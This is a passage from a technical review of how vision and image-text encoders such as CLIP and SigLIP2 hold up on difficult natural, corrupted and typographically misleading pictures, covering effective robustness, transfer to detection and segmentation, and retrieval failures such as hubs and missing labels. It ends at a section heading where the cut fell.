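The three models' retrieval ranking is the reverse of their ImageNet ranking. Accuracy on shifted pictures doesn't predict retrieval any better, since Jina CLIP is the worst of the three on those pictures and the best at retrieval. Nomic was reporting on its own model, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the model's weakness at retrieval. Nussbaum and colleagues link the model's low retrieval score to their decision to keep the text encoder frozen. If they are right, much of the difference may not come from the image encoder.

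DataComp offers a cleaner comparison because only the training data changes at each scale. At the second-smallest scale, Gadre and colleagues compared seven main ways of filtering the same pool of 128 million image-text pairs. The filter that gave the highest ImageNet accuracy, 29.7%, kept images that resembled ImageNet's and had high CLIP similarity to their captions. It ranked sixth on retrieval, scoring 23.1 compared with 25.6 for the best filter.

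The disagreement persisted at the largest scale but was smaller. The same filter again led on ImageNet, with 79.2% against 75.5% for the filter used to build the public LAION-2B dataset, but the LAION filter led on retrieval, with 62.0 against 60.8. Favouring images that resemble ImageNet's probably removes some of the everyday scenes that retrieval tests contain.

Captions can make a larger difference. Gadre and colleagues trained one model on LAION-COCO, a dataset of web images with machine-written captions, and another of the same design on a mixture of filtered web data and other collections. The LAION-COCO model scored 35.5% on ImageNet, against 63.5% for the other, but was slightly better at retrieval (49.4 against 47.1). Machine-written captions usually describe a scene, as the search queries in these tests do, while captions from the web may only name a product. This would explain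 the result, but the experiment did not test it.

Gadre and colleagues note that in a 2022 study of how contrastive encoders improve with scale, Cherti and colleagues also found that models rank differently on classification and retrieval.

### Measuring robustness separately from accuracy

The second link requires a measure of robustness that doesn't just reflect how good a model is in general. Taori and colleagues give an example with two classifiers. The first scores 80% on ordinary pictures and 75% on shifted ones, and the second scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on both sets, but it loses 14 points under the shift, compared with 5 for the first.

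Their solution, effective robustness, compares a model with what is normal for its ordinary accuracy:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc<sub>1</sub> is accuracy on the ordinary test and acc<sub>2</sub> is accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the shifted accuracy expected of a standard model whose ordinary accuracy is acc<sub>1</sub>. Suppose standard models that score 80% on ordinary pictures usually score 68% on shifted ones, and those that score 90% on ordinary pictures usually score 80% on shifted ones. The first classifier then has an effective robustness of +7 points and the second has −4 points.

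Taori and colleagues estimated β by fitting a line to the accuracies of 78 standard classifiers. They converted each accuracy a to log(a/(1 − a)), which spreads out scores near 0% and 100%. The line fitted ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (r² = 1.00) and ObjectNet, which shows household objects in varied settings, nearly as well (0.95). For these shifts, a standard model's accuracy on the harder pictures can largely be predicted from its ordinary accuracy.

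A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. Taori and colleagues therefore also calculate relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a method brings compared with the same model without it:

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

One of their tests scores a classifier on its worst frame among several nearly identical video frames. Networks trained to resist pixel-perturbation attacks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on it, meaning they were steadier from frame to frame than their ordinary accuracy would suggest. But their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points for ResNet-50 models. The training had lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that they still got more of the difficult frames wrong than networks trained without it.

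Effective robustness also depends on which models are used to set the baseline. ImageNet-A required two lines, one for models less accurate than ResNet-50 and one for more accurate models. Gadre and colleagues found that CLIP models follow a separate, higher line than classifiers trained on ImageNet. A CLIP model can therefore look unusually robust compared with those classifiers but ordinary compared with other CLIP models.

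The formula would work for any task with an ordinary test and a shifted test. For detection, acc<sub>1</sub> and acc<sub>2</sub> would be detection scores, and β would come from standard detectors. Robustness would carry over to detection if encoders with high effective robustness as classifiers also had high effective robustness when used in detectors.

### Robust classifiers used for detection and segmentation

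Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, tested this second link with a simpler measure. They took classifiers of known robustness, used each as the encoder of a detector and a segmentation system, and applied the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to the test pictures. The performance drop is

$$D = 1-\frac{\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}P_c}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

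where P<sub>c</sub> is the score under corruption c and P<sub>clean</sub> the score on unaltered pictures. A detector that scores 40 on clean pictures and averages 30 on corrupted ones has a drop of 25%.

Yamada and Otani tested detection on COCO and segmentation on ADE20K. Three of their four encoders were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet: one regular model and two with extra training on distorted images, using ANT and DeepAug+. The fourth was Swin-T, a vision transformer of similar size that produces features at several resolutions and had no special robustness training.

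In the first experiment, the encoders were frozen and only the parts added for the new task were trained. The table gives the percentage lost under each group of corruptions, first for detection and then for segmentation.

| Frozen encoder | Noise | Blur | Digital | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular ResNet-50 | 36 / 49 | 44 / 29 | 21 / 17 | 18 / 26 |
| ResNet-50 with ANT | 22 / 18 | 39 / 23 | 18 / 13 | 16 / 26 |
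| ResNet-50 with DeepAug+ | 16 / 20 | 29 / 19 | 15 / 13 | 11 / 19 |
| Swin-T | 18 / 14 | 38 / 24 | 18 / 16 | 10 / 14 |

Robustness carried over here, at least in part. Both ResNets trained for robustness lost less performance than the regular one under every group of corruptions, although ANT's advantage in segmentation under weather corruptions was negligible. Swin-T did best under weather corruptions on both tasks, even without robustness training.

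The second experiment followed the more common practice of fine-tuning the whole network, including the encoder, on the new task. The specially trained ResNets still had smaller drops than the regular one at detection and segmentation, but the ranking no longer matched the one for classification. Swin-T had the smallest drop on both new tasks, although DeepAug+ had the smallest on ImageNet-C.

Yamada and Otani also fine-tuned the four networks on CIFAR-10, a classification dataset of very small pictures in ten classes. The regular ResNet-50 was the most robust there. So robustness gained on ImageNet did not carry over even to another classification dataset.

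Their explanation is that fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so it can erase robustness learned from distorted images, but it leaves the architecture unchanged. This fits the results, but the comparison doesn't isolate architecture. Swin-T and the ResNets also used different training settings, and the experiments included only these two types of network. The comparison among the three ResNets is more controlled.

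A further experiment supports part of the explanation. The pair fine-tuned a robust ResNet-50 for detection at several learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. At lower rates, the detector's score fell by a smaller percentage under corruption, but it was also lower on both clean and corrupted pictures. A worse detector can therefore show a smaller drop, so Taori and colleagues' second measure, relative robustness, matters here too.

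The same caution applies to networks trained against pixel-perturbation attacks. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) used such networks as starting points for 12 classification tasks, as well as for detection and instance segmentation, which outlines each object separately. Yamada and Otani cite it as evidence that this training can help with later classification tasks on clean pictures. They then tested how corruptions affect four ResNet-50s trained against attacks of increasing strength.

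The network trained against the weakest attacks had the smallest drop on ImageNet-C but the largest drop of the four after fine-tuning for detection or segmentation, so the classification ranking was misleading for these tasks. Yamada and Otani conclude that training against attacks does not help robustness carry over. Their results can also be read more favourably, because the networks trained against stronger attacks lost a smaller share of their scores on the new tasks, though they started from lower scores.

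These results are now mainly of historical interest. The main comparison used networks of 25 to 28 million parameters trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures, while current encoders may learn from billions of image-text pairs. The study did not test current systems, but its frozen experiment is closer to how developers use an encoder such as DINOv3, and its fine-tuned experiment is closer to a multimodal model whose encoder is trained further.

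The use of corruptions is a larger limitation, because robustness to them was only weakly related to robustness under a natural shift in Taori and colleagues' tests. Yamada and Otani chose corruptions because a program can add noise or artificial snow to any picture, so the same test works for classification, detection and segmentation. Most natural-shift datasets, including ImageNet-A, were designed for classification and lack the boxes and outlines that the other two tasks need.

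Some detection datasets, including Natural Adversarial Objects and COCO-O, use unmodified pictures. A low score on one of them shows that a detector struggles with those pictures, but not whether robustness carried over from classification. To find that out, researchers would also have to measure how robust each detector's encoder is in classification, and compare detectors that differ only in their encoder.

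## Retrieval: how natural images and captions cause wrong rankings

Retrieval is easier to test than detection because it needs no boxes or outlines. A test consists of queries, a gallery of items to search, and labels marking the correct items for each query. Text-to-image retrieval uses a sentence to search images, and image-to-text retrieval uses an image to search captions. Image-to-image retrieval uses an image to search other images, as when someone photographs a bird and looks for other pictures of the same species.

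An ordinary photograph can cause errors when its embedding matches its own caption poorly, or when it matches other captions so well that it outranks the photographs they describe.

### Recall@k on a gallery of four photographs

Suppose a gallery holds four photographs. A shows a man throwing a ball to a dog in a park, B shows a dog sleeping on the grass, C shows a child holding a kite on a lawn, and D shows a bus. The table gives invented similarity scores, with the correct pairs in bold.

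| Caption | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man throwing a ball to a dog | **0.31** | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| A dog asleep on the grass | 0.29 | **0.28** | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| A child with a kite | 0.26 | 0.25 | **0.24** | 0.13 |
| A red bus in traffic | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.17 | **0.29** |

Text-to-image retrieval compares the scores along each row. For the four captions, the correct photographs rank first, second, third and first, so recall@1 is 50%, recall@2 is 75% and recall@3 is 100%. Image-to-text retrieval compares the scores down each column. Every photograph scores highest with its own caption, so recall@1 is 100%. Zero-shot classification works the same way, with labels in place of captions.

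Papers differ in how they calculate recall when a query has several correct answers. In COCO, for example, each image has five captions, and many papers count an image-to-text search as successful if any of the five ranks first. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) instead defines recall as the share of all correct items that appear in the top k. By that definition, recall@1 can't exceed 20% for a query with five correct captions.

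### Hubs

Photograph A comes first for three of the four captions, although it is correct for only one. An item that ranks high for many unrelated queries is a hub. To find hubs, researchers count how often each item x appears among the top k results, a number that *NeighborRetr* (2025) calls its k-occurrence:

$$N_k(x)=\#\{q : x \text{ is among the top } k \text{ results for } q\}$$

Here N<sub>1</sub> is 3 for A, 1 for D and 0 for B and C. Items that appear in very few lists, such as B and C, are antihubs.

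Some images are natural hubs, meaning that they rank first for many captions that don't describe them. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) explains that items near the centre of a dataset are closer to everything else than items at its edge. When Zhang and colleagues searched COCO's 5,000 test images with 25,000 captions, one photograph came first for 102 captions, at most five of which were its own. This natural hub was fairly weak, since it affected about 0.4% of the searches. An image that they perturbed to act as a hub came first for more than 21,000 captions.

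Image-to-image search also has hubs. *GICDM* (2026) counted how often ImageNet pictures appeared among the five nearest neighbours of other pictures, using DINOv2 embeddings. The most frequent 1% appeared more than four times as often as average, and 10% never appeared. DINOv2 was the least affected of the image encoders compared. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) also found hubs in each of several text-to-video systems, which returned a few videos extremely often and others never.

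Classification has a related problem, in which the model assigns too many images to one label. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) shifted CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other, which researchers often expect to help. On ten classification datasets, a strong shift lowered accuracy and concentrated the predictions on a few labels.

A search engine can partly correct for hubs by penalizing images that score well with many queries. Alquwayfili, AlMeshal and colleagues (2026), in *MINER*, used cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), a method from word translation:

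$$\mathrm{CSLS}(t,i)=2s_{ti}-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j\in N_m(t)}s_{tj}-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{u\in N_m(i)}s_{ui}$$

The first sum covers the m images most similar to text t, and the second covers the m texts most similar to image i. The first sum is the same for every image in a search, so only the second can change the ranking.

With m = 2, the second average is 0.30 for photograph A, 0.275 for B and 0.23 for C. Doubling each photograph's score for the kite caption and subtracting its average gives 0.22 for A, 0.225 for B and 0.25 for C, so C moves from third place to first. Photograph B also ranks first in its own search, with 0.285 against the runner-up's 0.28, and recall@1 rises from 50% to 100%.

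The gains on real photographs are smaller. On COCO's test images, CSLS raised recall@1 from 36.3% to 42.7% for a large CLIP model and from 56.6% to 59.4% for SigLIP2, without any training. CSLS does not change the embeddings, so some of these encoders' wrong rankings came from how the scores were compared.

### Small objects in crowded photographs

A single embedding has to summarise everything in a picture, so it may retain little about a small object. Alquwayfili and colleagues built a test for this, ROCS (Rare Objects in Cluttered Scenes), from unaltered COCO and Flickr30K photographs. They counted the objects in each photograph with a segmentation model and kept the 10% of photographs with the most. They then looked for kinds of object that appeared only once and covered at most 5% of the picture. A generative multimodal model wrote captions that each mention one of these objects.

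| Encoder | Recall@1, ordinary COCO | Recall@1, ROCS from COCO |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 36.3% | 29.1% |
| SigLIP | 54.2% | 45.4% |
| SigLIP2 | 56.6% | 47.1% |

Recall fell even though the ROCS gallery is smaller (3,248 photographs against 5,000), which should make retrieval easier. The drop on Flickr30K was much larger, from 83.7% to 48.0% for SigLIP2, but some of it comes from the ROCS gallery being larger there (2,442 photographs against 1,000 in the standard test).

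SigLIP2 did worse when the object in the caption was small. With hubs corrected, it ranked the right photograph first for 41.4% of captions whose object had a bounding box covering less than 0.1% of the picture, compared with 75.7% when the box covered more than 10%.

A correct result on ROCS doesn't prove that the encoder represented the small object. Alquwayfili and colleagues took 801 searches that their improved system got right, covered the named object with a grey box and searched again. The correct photograph lost first place in 22% of cases, compared with 10% when they covered a random area of the same size. In most of the searches, the rest of the scene was apparently enough to identify the photograph.

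The improved system also embeds five overlapping crops of each photograph, in which a small object takes up more of the frame. Without the hub correction, these crops raised SigLIP2's recall@1 on ROCS from 47.1% to 49.1%, but they gave no clear benefit for the smallest objects.

The size of the gallery had a larger effect. When the group added other photographs until the gallery held 11,232, SigLIP's recall@1 on the same captions fell from about 45% to 38.7%. The hub correction's gain for SigLIP2 on the COCO captions also fell, from 3.2 points to zero, though SigLIP still gained 1.9 points on the Flickr30K captions. Alquwayfili and colleagues attribute this decline to a more varied gallery. Another possible reason is that the correction works best when every image is the right answer to some query, which is true in most tests but not in a real photo collection.

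### Near-duplicates and written words

Retrieval is also difficult when the gallery contains images or captions that differ from the correct one in a single detail. In *RoCOCO*, Park, Um and colleagues (2023) changed one noun in each of the 25,000 captions in COCO's test set, for example turning a woman's red umbrella into a red gun, and added the new captions to the gallery. They then tested 14 models on image-to-text retrieval.

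All 14 models did worse. Replacing nouns in captions with random words lowered the large CLIP model's recall@1 from 56.0% to 41.4%. For a version of BLIP fine-tuned on COCO, recall@1 fell from 81.9% to 48.4%. BLIP, which is trained to write captions as well as match them to images, ranked an altered caption first for 44% of the images.

These captions were partly tailored to models' weaknesses. Park and colleagues used four of the models to find the noun whose removal changed the caption's embedding least, then replaced that noun. However, they didn't keep only the captions that caused errors, and recall also fell for the ten models they hadn't used to choose the nouns.

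For text-to-image retrieval, Park's group blended each photograph with an unrelated one or pasted part of another photograph onto it. When the group added blended copies containing 90% of the original to the gallery, the large CLIP model's recall@1 fell from 36.1% to 25.5%. This result is harder to interpret because a faintly blended copy still shows what the caption describes. A person would usually choose the clean photograph, but ranking the copy first is a much smaller mistake than confusing an umbrella with a gun.

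Natural near-duplicates are common in personal photo collections because people take several pictures of the same scene. CLIP's embeddings may handle these badly, as they did with Li, Koh and Du's photographs of a mug to the left or right of a plate.

CLIP responds to written names as well as objects, so a search for "pizza" might rank a photograph of a restaurant sign above one of a pizza. Whether this is an error depends on what the person wanted. The tests of typographic interference measured classification, so they don't show how often signs outrank objects in a real search.

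### Correct results that count as errors

COCO retrieval tests accept only one image as correct for each caption, the photograph that the caption's writer was looking at. But "a man on a court swinging a tennis racket" describes many COCO photographs. If a search ranks another suitable picture first, the test counts it as an error.

Chun, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ECCV Caption*, measured how often this happens. Checking all 125 million combinations of test images and captions by hand was impractical, so they sampled 1,333 captions and 1,261 images as queries. For each query, they collected the top five results from each of five models. Crowd workers then judged 43,200 of these pairs, in batches that also contained a known match and a known mismatch to catch careless answers.

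The workers accepted about half of the pairs. After adding matches from an earlier dataset, Chun and colleagues had an average of 8.5 correct images per caption, compared with one in COCO, and 17.9 correct captions per image, compared with five in COCO. Nearly all of COCO's labels were right, but they covered only about 14% of the correct images the workers confirmed.

With the extra labels, the large CLIP model's recall@1, averaged over both directions, rose from 46.4% to 72.2%. If the sampled queries are typical, about half of the failures under the original labels were therefore acceptable results. However, some of the new labels are generous, because the group also accepted pairs that workers had marked as only partly matching.

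Recall@1 ignores everything below the top result, so Chun and colleagues also used a measure called mAP@R. If a query has R correct items, its score is

$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}P(i)\,\mathrm{rel}(i)$$

where rel(i) is 1 if result i is correct and 0 otherwise, and P(i) is the share of the first i results that are correct. The final figure is the average over queries.

Suppose a query has eight correct images. A search that gets only the top result right scores 100% on recall@1 but 12.5% on mAP@R. One that gets the top result wrong but the next seven right scores 0% and 66% respectively. People asked to compare such lists of results strongly preferred the second.

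Models ranked differently on the new test. Chun and colleagues compared the rankings of 25 models using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Recall@1 on COCO had a correlation of 0.65 with recall@1 on the new labels, but only 0.39 with mAP@R on the new labels. The rankings depend on both the labels and the measure, so a small difference in COCO recall@1 is weak evidence that one encoder is better at retrieval than another.

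The new labels are also biased, because workers judged only images and captions that one of the five models had proposed. PCME, a model designed to handle several correct matches, beats the large CLIP model on mAP@R (37.1 against 28.0) but loses on COCO recall@1 (38.0% against 46.4%). PCME may have benefited because one of the five models was a version of it, though another was a smaller CLIP model. Chun and colleagues found that the choice of proposing models could change the rankings and that using several reduced the problem.

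ROCS has missing labels too. In one author's check of 200 captions, 37% also fully described another highly ranked photograph. The ordinary embedding's recall@1 was 19% on those captions and 59% on the rest. Much of the difficulty of ROCS therefore comes from captions that fit more than one picture.

### Qiu and colleagues' tests of distribution shift

Researchers can alter an existing test instead of collecting new photographs and labels. *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift* (Qiu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) used this approach to test 12 models on five tasks: retrieval, captioning images, generating images from text, judging whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs, and judging whether a picture supports a statement.

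The group applied 17 changes to the images, each at five levels of severity. These included noise, blur, artificial weather, compression and repainting in another style. It also applied 16 changes to the text, such as typing errors, synonyms, deleted words and a switch to the passive voice. The group used a language model to check that each altered sentence stayed close in meaning to the original.

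Qiu and colleagues measured retrieval performance as the sum of recall@1, recall@5 and recall@10 for both image-to-text and text-to-image retrieval, so the maximum is 600. Their robustness measure, the MultiModal Impact score (MMI), is the share of performance lost, a measure Yamada and Otani also used for detection. The table gives the losses on Flickr30K, averaged over all changes of each kind.

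| Model | Lost when images change | Lost when text changes |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 8.3% | 5.9% |
| TCL, zero-shot | 24.2% | 11.0% |
| TCL, fine-tuned | 10.0% | 5.1% |
| ALBEF, fine-tuned | 8.7% | 4.5% |
| BLIP, fine-tuned | 9.2% | 3.9% |

Zero-shot CLIP's performance dropped the least when the images changed, and BLIP's dropped the least when the text changed. Fine-tuning more than halved the drop on altered images for TCL, another model trained on images with captions, but slightly increased it for CLIP, so these results don't support a general rule about fine-tuning.

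A model that loses less on altered images can still search them worse than a model that loses more. Zero-shot CLIP's total fell from 533.7 to 499.2 on altered images. ALBEF's fell by a larger share, from 577.7 to 527.3, but was still higher than CLIP's.

Qiu and colleagues found that zoom blur, which imitates a camera zooming during the exposure, was generally the most damaging change to images, though repainting the picture in another style did slightly more harm to zero-shot CLIP. Brightness changes did little harm to any model.

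Almost all of these changes are artificial. A program applied the blur, snow and noise to photographs that the models could otherwise handle, and Qiu and colleagues list this as a limitation. The results show how much particular kinds of damage harm retrieval, but not how well it works with real snow, unusual viewpoints or crowded scenes.

### The wording of the query

The text changes are closer to everyday use than the image changes, because people make typing errors and phrase searches differently. Typing errors lowered zero-shot CLIP's total on Flickr30K from 533.7 to 431.8, more than any image change did. Rewriting captions in a formal style lowered it only to 531.7. Inserting punctuation lowered it to 519.4 but left the fine-tuned TCL's score unchanged, so not every model is sensitive to punctuation.

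Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, studied query wording with a much larger gallery. They ran 190 queries from a public video-search competition on about a million still frames from online videos. They tested seven CLIP-type models with three kinds of rewording: small edits such as typos and punctuation changes, shortened or reordered queries, and paraphrases or synonyms.

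For each rewording, they compared the new ranking with the original using rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to agreement near the top. They defined instability as one minus this overlap, so identical rankings score 0 and rankings with nothing in common score 1. Using a statistical model, they estimated a baseline instability of 0.568, so harmless-looking rewordings often produced very different lists.

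Paraphrases and synonyms changed the results greatly. So did reducing a query to its nouns or keywords, which harmed the results more than shuffling the words. Tran and Rossetto conclude that CLIP often ignores word order but depends on adjectives and other modifiers.

A second measure, brittleness, compares the change in the results with the change in the query's embedding:

$$B=\log\left(\frac{\text{instability}\times d_{\text{between}}}{d_{\text{edit}}}\right)$$

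Here d<sub>edit</sub> is the distance between the embeddings of the original and reworded query, and d<sub>between</sub> is the average distance between different queries. Brittleness was highest for trivial edits such as adding a full stop, which barely moves the embedding but can still reorder the results.

Two of the models did better on both measures. One had extra training on text with altered characters, and the other used a large language model as its text encoder. The second model also did best on paraphrases but did poorly when Tran and Rossetto cut queries down to keywords.

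Neither measure shows whether the results got worse. A million video frames include many that fit a query equally well, and swapping one for another raises instability without harming the user. Brittleness is also divided by d<sub>edit</sub>, so it can be high for tiny edits even when few results change. The recall figures from Qiu and colleagues are better evidence of harm, although missing labels affect them too. Both studies used the same image encoder before and after changing the text, so these failures don't show how well it represents difficult pictures.

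### What a natural adversarial retrieval test would need

ImageNet-A keeps unaltered photographs on which a model failed, and none of the tests above selects photographs this way. ROCS comes closest because its photographs are unaltered, but it selects them for clutter and small objects. *ECCV Caption* samples its queries, and the other image tests alter their images.

Removing a photograph from a gallery changes the search results for the others, so ImageNet-A's method doesn't work for retrieval without changes. In the example of four photographs, it would discard A and D, which the encoder retrieved correctly. But without A, the search for the sleeping dog succeeds, so B is no longer a failure. A better method would keep the gallery fixed and select only the difficult queries.

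Complete labels would matter even more in a test filtered for failures than in an ordinary one, because the filtering also selects captions with missing labels. The ROCS audit allows a rough estimate of this effect. If 37% of captions have another good match and fail 81% of the time, while the other 63% fail 41% of the time, then about 54% of the failures involve a caption with another good match and might not be real errors.

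To prevent this, people would need to judge the top results from many different models. They would also need to update the labels, since a future encoder might find a correct photograph that no earlier encoder had ranked highly.

People would also have to confirm that they find each search easy. They could look at the query beside the correct photograph and its closest competitors, without being told which is correct, and the test would keep only queries on which they agreed. Someone would also have to check the captions, because 12% of the machine-written captions in the ROCS audit contained a false claim. Running each query in several wordings would help to separate photographs that an encoder represents badly from those it misses only because of one phrase.

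## One set of encoders tested on three tasks

Researchers need to test the same encoders on the same pictures in several tasks to find out whether encoders that struggle to classify difficult natural pictures also struggle with them in other tasks. Jia and colleagues attempted this in April 2026, running 22 models on classification, segmentation and VQA. They used ImageNet-A, pictures with misleading text, and animal pictures generated from optimised descriptions.

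### The models and their added components

Ten of the models are versions of CLIP. Three come from OpenAI, one has a ResNet encoder, and six are adversarially fine-tuned encoders, which were trained further to resist pixel-perturbation attacks. The other twelve are four versions each of SigLIP2, PaliGemma 2 and BLIP-2. PaliGemma 2 joins a SigLIP encoder to Google's Gemma 2 language model, and BLIP-2 joins a frozen encoder to a language model from the OPT or FLAN-T5 family.

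The classification test was zero-shot and excluded BLIP-2, whose design does not suit zero-shot classification. Segmentation and VQA need components beyond the encoder, and these differed between model families.

| Encoder family | Added for segmentation | Added for VQA |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ordinary and fine-tuned | CLIPSeg, a decoder that reads CLIP's intermediate layers | CLIP-ViL, with a small recurrent network to read the question |
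| SigLIP2 | A lightweight segmentation head | PaliGemma 2, with the Gemma 2 language model |
| BLIP-2 | A lightweight decoder | BLIP-2's own language models |

Each task also had an ordinary test for comparison: ImageNet for classification, PhraseCut for segmentation (outlining whatever a phrase describes), and VQA-v2 for questions about everyday photographs. For the text condition, the group digitally added misleading words to pictures from all three datasets.

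ImageNet-A and the generated animals came with class names but no outlines or questions. Jia and colleagues used Grounded-Segment-Anything to draw the outlines and OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the questions and answers.

### How the generated images are made

The method comes from *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* by Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024). They wrote a template with a fixed animal name and blanks for the number of animals, colour, appearance, gesture, background, weather and viewing angle. Each blank has its own list of words. The weather list has eight, including "sunny", "foggy" and "humid".

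The genetic algorithm described earlier then searches for the combination of words p with the highest score

$$F(p)=\mathrm{ASR}(p)+\lambda\,\mathrm{SEM}(p)$$

The attack success rate, ASR, is the share of images generated from p that the target classifier gets wrong. SEM measures whether the images still show the right animal:

$$\mathrm{SEM}(p)=\cos\big(E_I(G(p)),\,E_T(t)\big)$$

Here G(p) is a generated image, E<sub>I</sub> and E<sub>T</sub> are CLIP's image and text encoders, and t is a plain label such as "a photo of a cat".

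Descriptions with higher scores are more likely to become parents, and each word in a child comes from one of its two parents. Each word then has a 1% chance of changing at random. In each generation, the algorithm deletes two of the worst description's words from the lists, which reduces the number of images it needs to generate.

Zhu and colleagues set λ to 0.1, so the search rewards misclassified images far more than recognizable animals. With eight images per description, one more misclassified image adds 0.125 to the score. Raising the SEM similarity from 0.20 to 0.30, a large increase for CLIP, adds only 0.01.

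Even so, ten volunteers rated how clearly the images showed the animal, and gave those made with SEM 8.1 out of 10 and those made without it 3.3. That is a surprisingly large effect for such a small term, and the comparison used only 50 images of each kind. The volunteers also rated pictures from Midjourney, an earlier generator than Z-Image, which Jia and colleagues used.

A ResNet-101 classifier got only 4.1% of pictures wrong when they were generated from plain requests such as "generate an image of dog", so generated pictures are not difficult in themselves. Using random words from the lists raised the error rate to 36.5%, and using optimised words raised it to 84.7%. Pictures optimised against a ResNet also fooled eleven other classifiers at least 86% of the time, including two trained to resist pixel attacks.

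Zhu and colleagues also searched Google for real photographs using words that had caused errors, as in "A cat is stretching". The ResNet-101 misclassified 42% of the 50 photographs found this way, compared with 14% of 50 found with random words. These photographs are better evidence about natural difficulty than the generated pictures, but the samples are so small that the true difference could be anywhere from about 11 to 45 percentage points.

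### Test sets with misleading text

*Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) introduced RTA-100, the largest of the photographed text sets that Jia and colleagues drew on. It has 1,000 pictures in 100 categories, while the two earlier collections had 171 and 110 pictures. The model chooses among the names of the objects and the names on the tags, so the misleading word is always a possible answer. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) describes RTA-100 as partly synthetic, but Azuma and Matsui present it as a real-world dataset.

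Azuma and Matsui also added wrong names digitally to pictures from ten ordinary datasets. CLIP's average accuracy fell from 61.55% to 34.59%. The pictures were otherwise unchanged, so the added words caused the drop. On the three photographed collections, CLIP averaged 46.82%.

As a remedy, they trained a single vector, placed it before the class name in the label ("a photo of a [vector] dog"), and left both of CLIP's encoders unchanged. Average accuracy on the photographed collections rose to 64.52%. The image embeddings must therefore have contained information about the object in many of the pictures that CLIP got wrong, so part of the failure came from how CLIP compared the images with the labels.

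Misleading text also affects detection. When Azuma and Matsui used the same vector in a detector based on CLIP, the detector's AP50 rose by 16.0 points on COCO pictures with misleading text and barely changed on ordinary ones. AP50 counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half.

### What Jia and colleagues found

CLIP scored 38.25% on the generated images of ten animals, where guessing would score about 10%. The adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100, both lower than ordinary CLIP. SigLIP2 had the best results on nearly every classification test.

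*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports a score of 66% for ordinary CLIP on RTA-100. The difference from 31.6% is probably too large for fine-tuning alone to explain. Scores also depend on the size of the encoder and on which labels the model can choose from.

In segmentation, all the families did reasonably well on PhraseCut and much worse on the generated animals and on pictures with added text. SigLIP2 kept more of its performance than the others. Added text had little effect on BLIP-2, but its outlines were generally poor, particularly on ImageNet-A and the generated animals.

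In VQA, accuracy fell on all the difficult sets. The models labelled SigLIP2 were the most stable, and BLIP-2 did better with FLAN-T5 than with OPT. Jia and colleagues found that the generated animals caused the largest drops across the three tasks.

They also looked for causes inside the encoders. On pictures with misleading text, CLIP's heatmaps were concentrated on the words, and certain attention heads (the parallel units that mix information between patches) responded strongly to them. They found no such heads for ImageNet-A or the generated animals. If this is right, switching off a few heads might reduce interference from text but would not help much with the other two kinds of picture. The result also suggests that the three kinds of picture cause different failures, though the group calls them all natural adversarial.

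### What the comparisons can establish

The classification results are the easiest to interpret, because every encoder was tested on the same pictures and used its own text encoder to choose a label. SigLIP2's lead agrees with the high ImageNet-A scores that Bolya and colleagues reported for it. But these results don't show which part of SigLIP2's training is responsible, because SigLIP2 differs from CLIP in data, loss function and other respects.

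SigLIP2's lead in VQA is much weaker evidence about encoders. CLIP's answers came from a small network designed before large language models were common in VQA, while the "SigLIP2" answers came from PaliGemma 2, which has a far more capable language model. PaliGemma 2 could easily do better on difficult pictures for that reason, even if its encoder were worse. It also uses an encoder from the original SigLIP family, so the VQA test apparently did not include SigLIP2.

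Changing the language model in BLIP-2 affected how well the system handled misleading text and generated animals. Even this comparison is not entirely clean, because one of the OPT models was given a few worked examples before answering, while the other BLIP-2 models were given none.

Ordinary and fine-tuned CLIP used the same added components, so differences in their results are more likely to come from the encoder. But a component trained on ordinary CLIP's features may work badly with a fine-tuned encoder because the encoder's features have changed, even if they contain just as much information.

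The questions are another source of uncertainty. Suppose a model answers 70% of VQA-v2 questions correctly but only 50% of GPT-4o's questions about ImageNet-A. The pictures may be harder, GPT-4o's questions may be harder, or its answers may be wrong. Marking by exact match could also count "couch" as an error when GPT-4o wrote "sofa". The group could have isolated the effect of the pictures by having GPT-4o write questions about ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes and comparing the scores.

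Segmentation has the same problem. PhraseCut's outlines came with the dataset, but a model drew the outlines for ImageNet-A and the generated animals. If the model outlined a feeder instead of the hummingbird beside it, a system that found the bird would score lower than one that also outlined the feeder. People could check a sample of the outlines to estimate how often this happens.

The largest drops came from the least natural pictures. These drops show that CLIP can fail on unusual combinations of ordinary words, but they do not measure how often it fails on photographs that people take. Jia and colleagues did not test retrieval, so their results do not show whether the encoders that lost the most accuracy would also rank search results badly.

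### How TeCoA and FARE fine-tune an encoder

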